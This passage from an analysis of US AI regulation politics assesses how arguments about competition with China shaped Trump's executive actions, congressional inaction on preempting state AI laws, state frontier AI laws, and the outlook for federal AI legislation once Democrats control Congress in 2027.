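The objection has worked best on Trump. He can stop an executive order by himself in a morning, so opponents of the order had to persuade only him, and he already disliked regulation. But his chief of staff and Treasury secretary could change his mind just as quickly, and they largely did so within two weeks.

In Congress, the objection's success has depended on which side needed the votes. In 2025 its supporters fell far short of the majority they needed to ban state AI laws. In September 2026 they needed only inaction from Congress, and they got it. A new federal law normally has to pass both houses and get the president's signature, so even a weak argument against regulation starts with an advantage. Lawmakers in three states, where Washington's deadlock doesn't apply, heard the same warnings about China and still passed frontier AI laws.

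The public has had the least influence on federal decisions, even though polls show public support for rules. Few people vote on AI alone, and campaigns rarely address the questions that affect America's lead over China, such as how long a test should last.

Trump's position after the election was less absolute than it had been in May. In early November, according to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails" provided they didn't leave America far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The two remarks are compatible if he will accept light rules. A disclosure law or a 30-day test would easily meet his early November condition, but a long pause in America alone would not.

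Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, so Johnson will no longer decide which bills the House votes on. Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation and that some senators want a special committee on AI. But most bills will still need some Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses.

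The bills that some Republicans already say they want therefore have the best chance. Johnson has endorsed independent auditors and transparency, and Sacks wants a single national framework. The 2025 ban would have blocked state laws without offering federal protections in return. A bill that combined audits with some preemption might attract senators who rejected the ban, but it could also lose Democrats who want states free to go further.
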